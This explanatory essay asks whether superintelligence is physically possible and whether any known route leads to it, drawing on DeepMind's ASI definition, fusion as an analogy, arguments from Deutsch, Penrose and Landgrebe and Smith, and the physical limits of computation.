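# Is superintelligence physically possible, and is there a known way to build it?

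## What separates "physically possible" from "we know how to build it"?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual work. Discussions of whether it will arrive often conflate the claim that the laws of physics allow such a machine with the claim that somebody knows how to build it. The first claim can be true while the second is false, and evidence for the first is often weak evidence for the second.

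Something is physically possible if no law of physics forbids it, even if no one knows how to bring it about. A route is a proposed method of building a superintelligence. It counts as a known route only if people can state all its steps, have the resources to carry them out, and have good reason to think they would produce superintelligence.

### Defining superintelligence

Both claims depend on how capable the machine has to be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The ASI definition excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human,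 and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels in only one domain.

Genewein and colleagues imagine the group as tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years on a single problem, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000, that means improving on 200,000 person-years of expert work within a year. The ASI may itself be a collective of millions of copies running in parallel.

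The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a comparison with "humans" has no fixed meaning unless the tools are specified. Without this limit, the experts could spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then give it the problem, so no machine could ever outperform them.

The best-known older definition is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition is as broad as DeepMind's but doesn't specify which humans, or how many, the machine must outperform. A system that outperformed every individual chemist, lawyer and engineer, but not the combined output of a research field, would arguably meet Bostrom's definition but not DeepMind's. Bostrom also described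 a collective form, which the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* summarises as many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. If a corporation or a scientific community counts as a cognitive system, this comes closer to DeepMind's standard, although "current" means the threshold rises as human organisations improve.

A lower bar for superintelligence changes the answer to both questions. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (AI Impacts, 2022) counts a set of AI systems as superhuman if together they match humans on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them on some. Most of the case for physical possibility then rests on observation. Humanity as a whole can already do any task as well as the most proficient human, so a system with that range can exist.

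The question of how to build superintelligence also looks much closer to settled under this definition. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models are already superhuman in many respects and mainly lack generality. Their examples of recent AI work include producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and translating a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. Someone who adopts this lower bar only has to explain how AI will fill its remaining gaps. DeepMind's bar demands much more, since no existing system meets it and nobody can point to an example to settle whether superintelligence is possible or whether we know how to build it. Under DeepMind's definitions, a system that performed at expert level in every domain, but no higher, would fall between AGI and ASI.

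### From coherent to demonstrated

The statement that something "can be done" may mean any of the following, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. *Logically coherent.* The description contains no contradiction. A program that correctly predicts, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running fails even this test.
2. *Permitted by physics.* No natural law rules it out. A radio that signals faster than light is coherent, but physics forbids it.
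3. *Affordable with obtainable resources.* People could get hold of the matter, energy, time and computation that it needs. A star built to order passes the test of physics and fails this one.
4. *Specified in outline.* Somebody can name the main stages, as engineers can for a crewed journey to Mars.
5. *Specified in steps that can be carried out.* Every stage comes down to things that people or machines are able to do now.
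6. *Demonstrated.* Somebody has done it.

The order is only approximate, because a mathematician can completely specify a method that no obtainable computer could run.

AI Impacts gives two examples of things that are physically possible but may stay out of reach. The first is a waterfall whose water moves exactly as the water of Niagara Falls did over the last ten minutes. Physics allows this, because it has just happened, but nobody may ever be able to make it happen again on purpose. The second is finding an input that produces a given output from a hash function, a procedure that scrambles any input into a short string of characters. Even when such an input certainly exists, finding it can be hopeless.

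AI Impacts gives two reasons why people might be unable to build something that is physically possible. Either nobody can turn the description into an actionable specification, or the specification is too hard to carry out, for instance because it requires control over individual particles. In its view, neither reason appears to apply to superintelligence, so physical possibility strongly suggests that people can build one.

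This argument is persuasive about the second cause. The waterfall calls for one exact arrangement of water, whereas many different machines might qualify as superintelligent, and none of them obviously needs particle-by-particle assembly. The first cause is harder to dismiss. "A system that outperforms 20,000 experts" identifies a machine by its results, much as a hash value identifies an input by its output, without providing a design. Physics does not settle how hard it will be to find one. In a separate argument that bears on this more directly, AI Impacts reasons that present AI systems already do many human-like tasks at some level, so it would be surprising if human-level performance required utterly different methods. That argument relies on the record of machine learning, and it supports human-level AI better than it supports a machine that can outdo a whole research field.

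### Fusion power as an example

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The Sun proves that fusion is physically possible, but engineers cannot copy its method, which relies on the gravity of a body about 330,000 times as heavy as the Earth. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* explains that engineers on Earth must heat the fuel above 100 million degrees Celsius and keep it hot, dense and stable for long enough to react.

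One laboratory has done this with a net gain of energy, in a limited sense. The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at a small fuel target. On April 7, 2025, it produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a ratio (called the target gain) of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility.

Making the laser light takes a lot of electricity, however. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility's ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion*, written when the best gain was 1.5, says the laser needs around 400 megajoules of electricity a shot. By that figure, the record shot's energy output was about 2% of the electricity used. Riccardo Betti of the University of Rochester told the magazine that a power plant would need gains of at least 50 to 100, even with much more efficient lasers. The plant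 would also have to fire several times a second, compared with about once a day at the facility, and its targets could cost a few tens of cents each at most, compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars for the existing ones.

Other groups confine the fuel with magnets, and none of them has yet reached net fusion energy. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) makes the case for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company with every reason to be optimistic, but acknowledges that only the laser facility has done so. In August 2026 the company expected to start running its own test machine, SPARC, within months. In April it had applied to connect a later plant to a large US power grid, the first such application from a fusion company. Scientific American's *Could fusion energy soon join the U.S. power grid?* gives the early 2030s as the plant's planned opening.

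A rival, Helion, has promised Microsoft 50 megawatts by 2029. It once projected net electricity by 2024, but by June 2026 it had published no results confirming any. In September, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging on its dates. Fusion firms have raised $14.2 billion since 2021 for a technology that remains unproven at commercial scale, according to *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026).

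Some of the missing steps have more to do with the machine and its fuel than with the reaction. The most practical fuel mixture gives off fast neutrons that degrade the equipment around it. It also contains tritium, a form of hydrogen that barely exists in nature and has a half-life of 12 years, so a plant would have to breed its own supply. Even so, Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that a pilot plant in the 2030s is feasible.

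Fusion therefore sits at several places on the scale. Experiments have demonstrated net energy from a target. Physics permits a commercial power station, and there is an outline of how to build one, but only some of the steps are ready. A person who says "we have achieved fusion" and another who says "nobody knows how to build a fusion plant" may agree on every fact.

### Counting computation

Whether an AI system is affordable depends largely on how much computation it needs. Computation is usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the price of a laser-fusion target has to fall by about six orders of magnitude. Effective compute is raw computation multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If a new training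 method reaches the same performance with a third of the FLOPs, every existing computer can do the work of three. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three yearly factors: 1.5 for the computation a dollar buys, 2.5 for the money spent on hardware, and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. They stress that each factor is uncertain. One estimate they cite puts the gain from algorithms at 6 a year, which would double the product. Effective compute measures what goes into AI, so a tenfold increase in it need not make a system ten times as capable.

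### How a route can fall short

Some methods are fully specified but require too much computation to run. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, specifies precisely how the agent chooses its actions, but no computer can run it exactly. More money would not solve this problem. Someone would have to find an approximation that keeps most of the ability while using a tiny fraction of the computation.

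A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain that behaves as that brain does. The goal is clear enough that people could recognise success, but nobody can yet scan and simulate a human brain in the necessary detail. Commercial fusion also has a clear goal, but engineers cannot yet carry out all the steps needed to reach it. Outsiders can follow progress on such projects fairly well because engineers can list what is missing and report when they have supplied it.

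Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computation. AI companies do this routinely, at great expense, but nobody knows how capable the models will eventually become. Genewein and colleagues say the main uncertainty about scaling is how increases in scale translate into capabilities. Fusion researchers, by contrast, can calculate how hot and dense a plasma must be, and for how long, to release more energy than it absorbs, and they can measure how far they are from that point. AI researchers have no comparable formula for the effective compute at which a model would outperform 20,000 experts.

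Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, has the same problem and less data. The automation of AI research has only just begun, and Genewein and colleagues see no historical precedent on which to base a forecast. They think capabilities might explode, taper off fairly quickly, or do anything in between.

| Route | What it is | Why it is not yet a known route |
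|---|---|---|
| AIXI | A mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent | Exact but unaffordable: no computer can run it exactly |
| Whole brain emulation | A computer model that behaves as a particular brain does | Clear goal, but nobody can yet carry out the steps |
| Scaling | Larger models, more data, more computation | Companies can carry out the steps, but nobody knows where they end |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems that do AI research | The steps have begun, but nobody knows where they end |

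These placements can change, and the routes can affect one another. Genewein and colleagues, who count scaling and recursive improvement among four pathways from AGI to ASI, expect progress on several at once, with gains on one speeding up the others. AI systems that were good at research might find more efficient training algorithms, or some of the steps that brain emulation lacks. A forecaster who judges each route separately can therefore underestimate the chance that a combination works. But a plan that relies on AI systems to find the missing steps is open-ended too, because nobody knows how far their research will get.

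## Does the human brain show that superintelligence is physically possible?

No machine yet meets DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, so the usual case that one is physically possible starts from the human brain. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, made a large part of this case in a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argued that AGI "must be possible" because of a deep property of the laws of physics. He saw no conflict between this and his claim, in the same essay, that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who died in 1954, would have been.

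Deutsch uses "AGI" more strictly than DeepMind does. He means a program with every cognitive ability that people have, above all the ability to create new explanations. Extended to superintelligence, the argument runs:

1. The human brain is a physical object, and its activity produces human intelligence.
2. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object as precisely as anyone wants.
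3. Therefore a computer could run a program with human-level intelligence.
4. People could make that program faster, give it more memory, copy it and improve its design.
5. Therefore a machine could be far more intelligent than a human.

### Simulating a brain

Most scientists accept that thinking depends on the physical brain, since injuries, drugs and electric currents all alter how people think. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul does the thinking can reject this premise, and therefore the argument. Doubts about machine consciousness matter less, because DeepMind defines superintelligence by performance. A machine that outdid 20,000 chemists would count as superintelligent whether or not it felt anything.

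The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm makes nobody wet, so a simulated brain need not think. He may be right about experience, but the objection doesn't affect performance. A simulated mathematician who finds a proof has produced a real proof, which anybody can check. Searle also pointed out that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraph systems, and he regarded the computer as one more metaphor. Deutsch replied that the universality of computers is not a metaphor, because it follows from the known laws of physics.

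The idea of universality dates from 1936, when Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at what is now called the Church-Turing thesis. According to the thesis, a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. A single "universal" Turing machine can run the program of any other. The thesis does not settle whether a brain, or any other natural object, does something that no calculation can match.

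In a 1985 paper, Deutsch restated the Church-Turing thesis as the physical principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Turing machines cannot do this under classical physics, because quantities such as position vary continuously and a machine that works in discrete steps can only approximate them. Deutsch described a quantum version of the Turing machine and showed that it is compatible with the principle if quantum theory is correct. An ordinary computer can simulate the quantum one to any desired accuracy, though it may need exponentially more time.

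How firmly this settles the matter is disputed. Deutsch wrote, in a passage of the full essay quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, that universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. Genewein and colleagues call the assumption that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process a widely accepted conjecture. Deutsch derived his result from quantum theory, but physicists have no accepted theory that combines quantum theory with gravity, so both descriptions are defensible. It would be surprising if that gap mattered for an object as small and warm as a brain. Universality also doesn't limit the computing resources a simulation needs, so one that took a billion years over each thought would satisfy it.

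Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) gives a simpler version of the argument that doesn't rely on universality. If a brain can be intelligent, a machine should be able to be intelligent too. This shows only that some arrangement of matter can be intelligent. Universality implies that the arrangement can be a computer program, which people can copy, speed up and edit.

### One brain or all of them

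A single brain is limited evidence that one machine could do every job because, as AI Impacts points out, no human can match every other human at every task. A brain may have room for the knowledge of only one career. If so, a machine that could do any job would need more storage than a brain, and might cost more.

AI Impacts repairs the argument by treating all human brains as one system, which has the full range of human abilities. To keep costs comparable, it counts only the labour of the person who does each task, not the upkeep of everyone else.

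Like a brain, a research field of 20,000 people is a physical system, so matter can do what such a field does in ten years. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires better results than the field's in a tenth of the time. Twenty thousand simulated experts, each running somewhat more than ten times as fast as a person, should meet that standard on any problem that requires only thought. If human-level programs are possible, superintelligence on such problems depends mainly on running enough of them fast enough.

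People can already make human-level intelligence by having children, but AI Impacts notes that this doesn't directly show that they can make it in any other form.

### Beyond the human level

Human ability would be the upper limit only if brains were close to the best that is physically possible. They are on a few tasks, and AI Impacts gives the examples of noughts and crosses, which people can play perfectly, and choosing lunch from a menu, where a better decision would gain very little. People turned out not to be close to the best possible at Go, and even a task they do perfectly can be done faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts knows of no careful estimate of how much improvement is possible across all tasks, but the brain evolved under limits on its energy use and on head size at birth, and neither limit applies to computers.

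AI Impacts also cites Bostrom's comparison of brain and computer components. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, roughly ten million times as often. Light carries signals about a million times as fast as nerves do. These ratios don't show that a machine could think ten million times as fast as a person, because a processor needs many ticks to reproduce what one neuron does.

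According to Genewein and colleagues, digital minds have several advantages over human ones, and these advantages grow as computers improve. An AI can take in several books within seconds, think faster or follow more lines of thought at once, and hold far more in working memory. It can move to a better computer, and its operators can copy it along with everything it has learned. Copies can share their experience directly, including the changes that learning makes to their internal settings, whereas a surgeon with 20 years of practice can pass on only part of what they have learned.

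Brains keep some advantages. Genewein and colleagues concede that analogue computation might use less energy than digital computation. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate only slowly, and that machines with fast connections might never need such models. Training on human writing seems to give machines many human abstractions anyway, though it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

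None of this guarantees that whoever builds a human-level machine will be able to improve it. In his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that human-level AI will probably come from an extendible method, that its developers will soon be able to extend the method, and that doing so will yield AI above the human level.

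Whether a way of creating human-level intelligence can be extended to create superintelligence depends on the method. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot refine the process to get a genius. Chalmers thought that brain emulation might not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, since developers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train for longer.

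To get from slightly above human level to superintelligence, Chalmers needs the stronger assumption that each generation of AI can design a successor that improves on it by a similar proportion. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as capable as the first designer. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers acknowledged that diminishing returns like these could be an obstacle. They would weaken his route to superintelligence, but not the argument from speed and numbers.

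### A thousand copies at a thousand times the speed

Suppose a program is as capable as one human researcher, and someone runs 1,000 copies of it for a year, each 1,000 times as fast as a person. Each copy does 1,000 years of thinking, so together they do a million. That is five times the 200,000 person-years that DeepMind's 20,000 experts put in over their decade, done in a tenth of the time. If the copies never rest, the lead is larger. A person who works 2,000 hours a year is at work for less than a quarter of it, so a million years without a break equals about 4.4 million working years, or 22 times the experts' total.

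This counts as superintelligence only if several further assumptions hold. The copies have to be experts, or able to become experts. An AGI in DeepMind's sense is only as capable as the median person, and a million years of work at that level might never produce a result that takes a brilliant specialist a month. Ten years of study would take less than four days at this speed, and the operators could train one copy and then duplicate it. Each copy would also have to stay productive for 1,000 years of its own time, which no human mind has ever done.

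The copies must also think differently from one another. If they all have the same ideas, the group has done only 1,000 years of useful thinking, 1/200 of the experts' total. Ignoring time for rest, the 1,000 copies must achieve as much as 200 fully independent researchers working at the same speed, after any losses from poor coordination, to equal that total.

Deutsch doubts that copies would help much. In a September 2025 podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he said that an exact clone of a person would add almost no economic value, because the two would compete for the same job. He appealed to the law of comparative advantage, which explains why people who differ gain by trading. But the law doesn't limit total output. Two identical bakers have no reason to trade bread, but together they bake twice as much as one would. The operators could also give each copy a different problem,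 and the copies would then stop being identical.

Deutsch is readier to accept the benefits of speed. He agreed in the interview that a pure mathematician who could think ten times as fast would think ten times as much, but added that an astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite will still wait three years. Similarly, a team might spend one year of a ten-year project waiting for experiments. If the team thought 1,000 times as fast, the other nine years would shrink to about three days, and the project would still take just over a year. If the team spent half its time waiting, the project would take at least five years, however fast anyone thought.

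So the thousand copies could plausibly outdo a whole research field in mathematics, software or theoretical physics. In subjects that depend on slow experiments, such as clinical trials, they would need better experiments or good simulations to work ten times as fast. Whether the copies meet DeepMind's definition depends largely on how many tasks involve waiting. They would also need as much computing power as a million copies running at human speed.

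### Penrose on understanding

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies that a computer could simulate everything a brain does. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, a statement about numbers that is true but that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that if a mathematician's reasoning amounted to such a set of rules, the mathematician could study the rules, construct the Gödel statement and see that it is true, which the rules cannot establish. He concluded that mathematical understanding goes beyond any set of rules, and therefore beyond any computer.

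The usual reply is that the Gödel statement is true only if the rules are consistent. To see that it is true, mathematicians would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, which they don't. They make mistakes, and the rules that describe a brain would be far too long for anyone to check. A computer can prove that its Gödel statement is true if its rules are consistent, and human mathematicians seem able to prove only the same about themselves.

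Penrose also needs a physical process that no computer can simulate. He proposed that such a process occurs when a quantum system settles from several possible states into one, and he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the brain's warmth would destroy the necessary quantum states within about 10^-13 seconds, whereas neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated much longer times. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that he and most researchers in the quantum theory of computation found quantum explanations of the brain's abilities implausible.

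Even if Penrose is right, superintelligence remains physically possible. Brains would then use non-computable physics, and his argument doesn't rule out building other objects that use it too. His claim also matters less if machines can do the work without whatever he means by understanding. Mathematics was his main example of what computers cannot do, and ordinary computers now do a good deal of it. Genewein and colleagues cite recent AI proofs of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and of a result on how the equations of fluid flow can break down.

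### Landgrebe and Smith on complexity

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, reach a similar conclusion without appealing to unknown physics. They argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. Such systems constantly take in energy, their parts interact in changing ways, and their behaviour depends on context. Their past therefore gives no stable statistical pattern for predicting their future. Landgrebe and Smith infer that no mathematics can model a mind adequately, whether scientists write the equations or a machine learns them from data. Since a computer can run only mathematical models, they conclude that it can never equal human intelligence.

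They have a strong case that nobody will ever predict in detail what a particular person will think next year. Weather forecasters face the same difficulty, because tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless after a couple of weeks. A weather model can still produce realistic storms indefinitely, though not the ones that actually occur. An intelligent machine likewise has to solve problems but doesn't have to reproduce anyone's train of thought, just as two people can both be intelligent without thinking exactly alike.

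The argument also concerns what people can model rather than what can physically exist. If a brain obeys computable laws, a program that simulates it exists in the mathematical sense, even if nobody ever writes it. Landgrebe and Smith would then have shown only that one route to superintelligence is closed. Their more specific claim in the first edition, that machines would not master human language, has held up poorly, since ChatGPT appeared a few months later.

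### Are humans already universal explainers?

Deutsch rejects much of the argument's final step. He holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything another mind can. On this view, a machine could be faster and have more memory than a person, but it could not have thoughts that people could never understand.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch argued that the brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit the programs it can run, and technology can extend both. He added that if some insight needed a special piece of brain that humans lack, that piece would interact with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could calculate the same signals, and a person fitted with one would gain the missing ability.

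The astronomer Martin Rees takes the opposite view. As Deutsch describes it, Rees thinks that just as humans can comprehend quantum mechanics and apes cannot, aliens might comprehend something that no human could, however much extra hardware the human had. On this view, there may be more steps above humans like the one from apes to humans. Deutsch thinks there was only one such step, from minds that cannot create explanations to minds that can.

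Deutsch's premises don't quite support his conclusion. A patient person with pencil and paper can carry out any program without understanding the result. A commenter in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* made this objection, and another replied, correctly, that Deutsch does not equate computing with explaining. But if the two are separate, the universality of computers cannot establish that human creativity is universal too, and Deutsch needs some other reason to think so. A weakness of Rees's position is that nobody can give an example of an idea that humans are unable to understand.

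Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults performed at the lowest level in a literacy survey, meaning they could not reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, their brains are perfectly adequate but they lack knowledge and motivation. Patel countered that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children might explain this, but he could not say what it was. Patel's explanation, that some brains work better than others, seems simpler.

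The dispute hardly matters for DeepMind's definition, because a large enough advantage in speed and memory might satisfy it even if humans could grasp every idea the system had. Deutsch argued in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that technology would equalise these advantages, because people would use the same hardware. But a person with a fast computer still reads and thinks at human speed. To keep up with a mind 1,000 times as fast, people would need to speed up their own thinking, which would make them close to superintelligent themselves. DeepMind also limits the experts in its comparison to the technology of 2010.

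### The missing theory

Deutsch also claimed in 2012 that research on AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and he blamed philosophical mistakes. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and that training a machine with rewards and punishments cannot produce this ability. Still, he thought it plausible that only one idea was missing. He reasoned that because humans have the ability and apes don't, the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA must contain the information needed to produce it. This underestimates the task, because chimpanzee DNA already builds a brain that can see, move and learn, and a programmer who starts from nothing has to supply all of that as well.

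Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have not changed Deutsch's mind. In the Sana interview he said that they had perhaps doubled his writing speed and were developing in a great direction, but one almost opposite to AGI. He was waiting for a published theory of what general intelligence is as the sign, rather than for anything a machine did. He has been more flexible elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and would be convinced if a future GPT-8 worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. The programme of the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* series lists a discussion with him about the limitations of LLMs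 on July 30, 2026.

By this standard, proofs of famous conjectures would not be enough on their own, because people had already chosen the problems. But Deutsch's own example counts against his demand for a theory. Evolution produced human creativity without one, so a theory cannot be strictly necessary. In his 2019 essay, he considered whether people might evolve AGIs from ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objected that the experiment, if it succeeded, would be the most immoral in history, because nobody knows how to carry it out without causing vast suffering.

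## How much more computing than a brain do the laws of physics allow?

The laws of physics limit how much computing can be done with a given amount of energy, matter and space. These limits help determine whether anyone could run a million human-level programs, or a thousand of them at a thousand times human speed. The limits on the heat that computers give off and on the speed of signals already affect chip design. The others that physicists have worked out are so high that no machine made of ordinary matter is likely to reach them.

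### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off at least kT ln 2 joules of heat for each bit of information it erases. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 kelvin) the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

The limit exists because the basic laws of physics never turn two different situations into exactly the same one. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so the information about its old value must go somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. A colder computer uses less energy to erase each bit, but on Earth a refrigerator then has to pump the heat out, which takes at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

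The limit doesn't apply to operations that lose no information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and a second NOT restores the original. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the information about which pair it was is lost. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can be done using only reversible steps. The Toffoli gate passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and because the inputs are kept, a second Toffoli gate can undo the step.

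*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Seth Lloyd, 2000) describes how a reversible computer can take energy from a battery, use it in a logic gate and return it afterwards. In principle, the computation gives off no heat. In practice, the computer has to store its intermediate results or carefully undo them, run slowly to limit losses, and give off at least Landauer's minimum heat for every error it corrects. Engineers have built small reversible circuits that waste less energy than ordinary ones, but mainstream processors don't work this way. Landauer's limit therefore applies to today's mainstream computers, but reversible computers could get below it.

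### Limits on speed and memory

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Each logical operation involves such a change, so a computer can perform at most 4E/h operations a second. The computer must contain this energy but need not use it up.

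Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that uses all its mass as energy. By E = mc², it has 9.0 × 10^16 joules, which allows up to 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among many parts doesn't change the total, because each part has less energy and runs more slowly.

In the 1960s, the biophysicist Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit, usually given as mc²/h. For a kilogram, it is 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second, a quarter of Lloyd's number. Lloyd notes that critics have faulted Bremermann's reasoning, partly for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus-Levitin theorem gives the limit a sounder basis.

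Nobody is likely to build Lloyd's laptop. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvin, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would send 4 × 10^26 watts through a single litre, slightly more than the Sun emits.

Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It would hold about 10^25 bits and perform about 10^40 operations a second. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, it would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, over 150 times the power of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Power and cooling would therefore constrain a conventional computer long before it reached the Margolus-Levitin limit.

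Gravity may lower Lloyd's limit. Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005), in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argue that no physical clock can be perfectly accurate, and that this adds errors to every quantum computation. These errors would lower the laptop's maximum to 10^47 operations a second, or 10^42 if it puts all its energy into one operation at a time. The argument relies on unproven ideas about quantum gravity. It doesn't change the figure of 10^40 for ordinary matter if the machine works in parallel.

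The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R and total energy E can store at most 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For a sphere about the size and mass of a human brain, this is about 3 × 10^42 bits. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. At about five bits each, they would store at most 5 × 10^15 bits.

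Only a black hole is known to reach Bekenstein's bound. A one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, and Lloyd calculates that it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. A brain-sized object that stored one bit on every atom would still be about 17 orders of magnitude below the bound for its size.

### Signal delay

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second. *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 post by Jacob Cannell on the online forum LessWrong, puts the top speed of nerve signals at about 100 metres a second and the speed of signals in computer wires at roughly half the speed of light.

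A nerve signal at top speed takes a thousandth of a second to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could have the same internal delays as a brain if it used light signals and thought at human speed. To keep the same delays relative to its thoughts, it would have to fit within 300 metres if it thought 1,000 times as fast, and within 30 centimetres if it thought a million times as fast.

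Chip designers already have to account for the speed of light. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) notes that light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI. A message could take 16 minutes to cross a computer spread around the Sun at the Earth's distance, so such a computer would have to operate more like a society than a single mind. It could still qualify as a superintelligence under DeepMind's definition, which allows for a collective of copies.

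### How much computing a brain does

The brain uses about 20 watts. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. A device that used all 20 watts to erase bits at this limit could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

A common estimate is that a computer would need 10^15 FLOP a second to match the brain. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how many bits each operation erases. An operation on two 8-bit numbers that keeps only an 8-bit result loses 8 bits, which the paper rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. On that basis, the brain's work amounts to 10^16 erasures a second, and Landauer's limit would allow about 700,000 times as many for the same power.

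The estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second is the least certain number in this calculation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. His main method counts the signals that pass through synapses. He assumes that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and that reproducing the effect of each signal, including learning, takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. Landauer's limit is about 70 million times the low estimate and 7,000 times the high one.

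The true figure could be above the range. Neurons may fire ten times as often as Carlsmith assumed, and their branches may do complicated processing of their own. Other brain cells, called glia, seem to take part in some computations. The figure could also be below the range, because the brain may use thousands of unreliable neurons to represent a handful of quantities that a computer could store directly.

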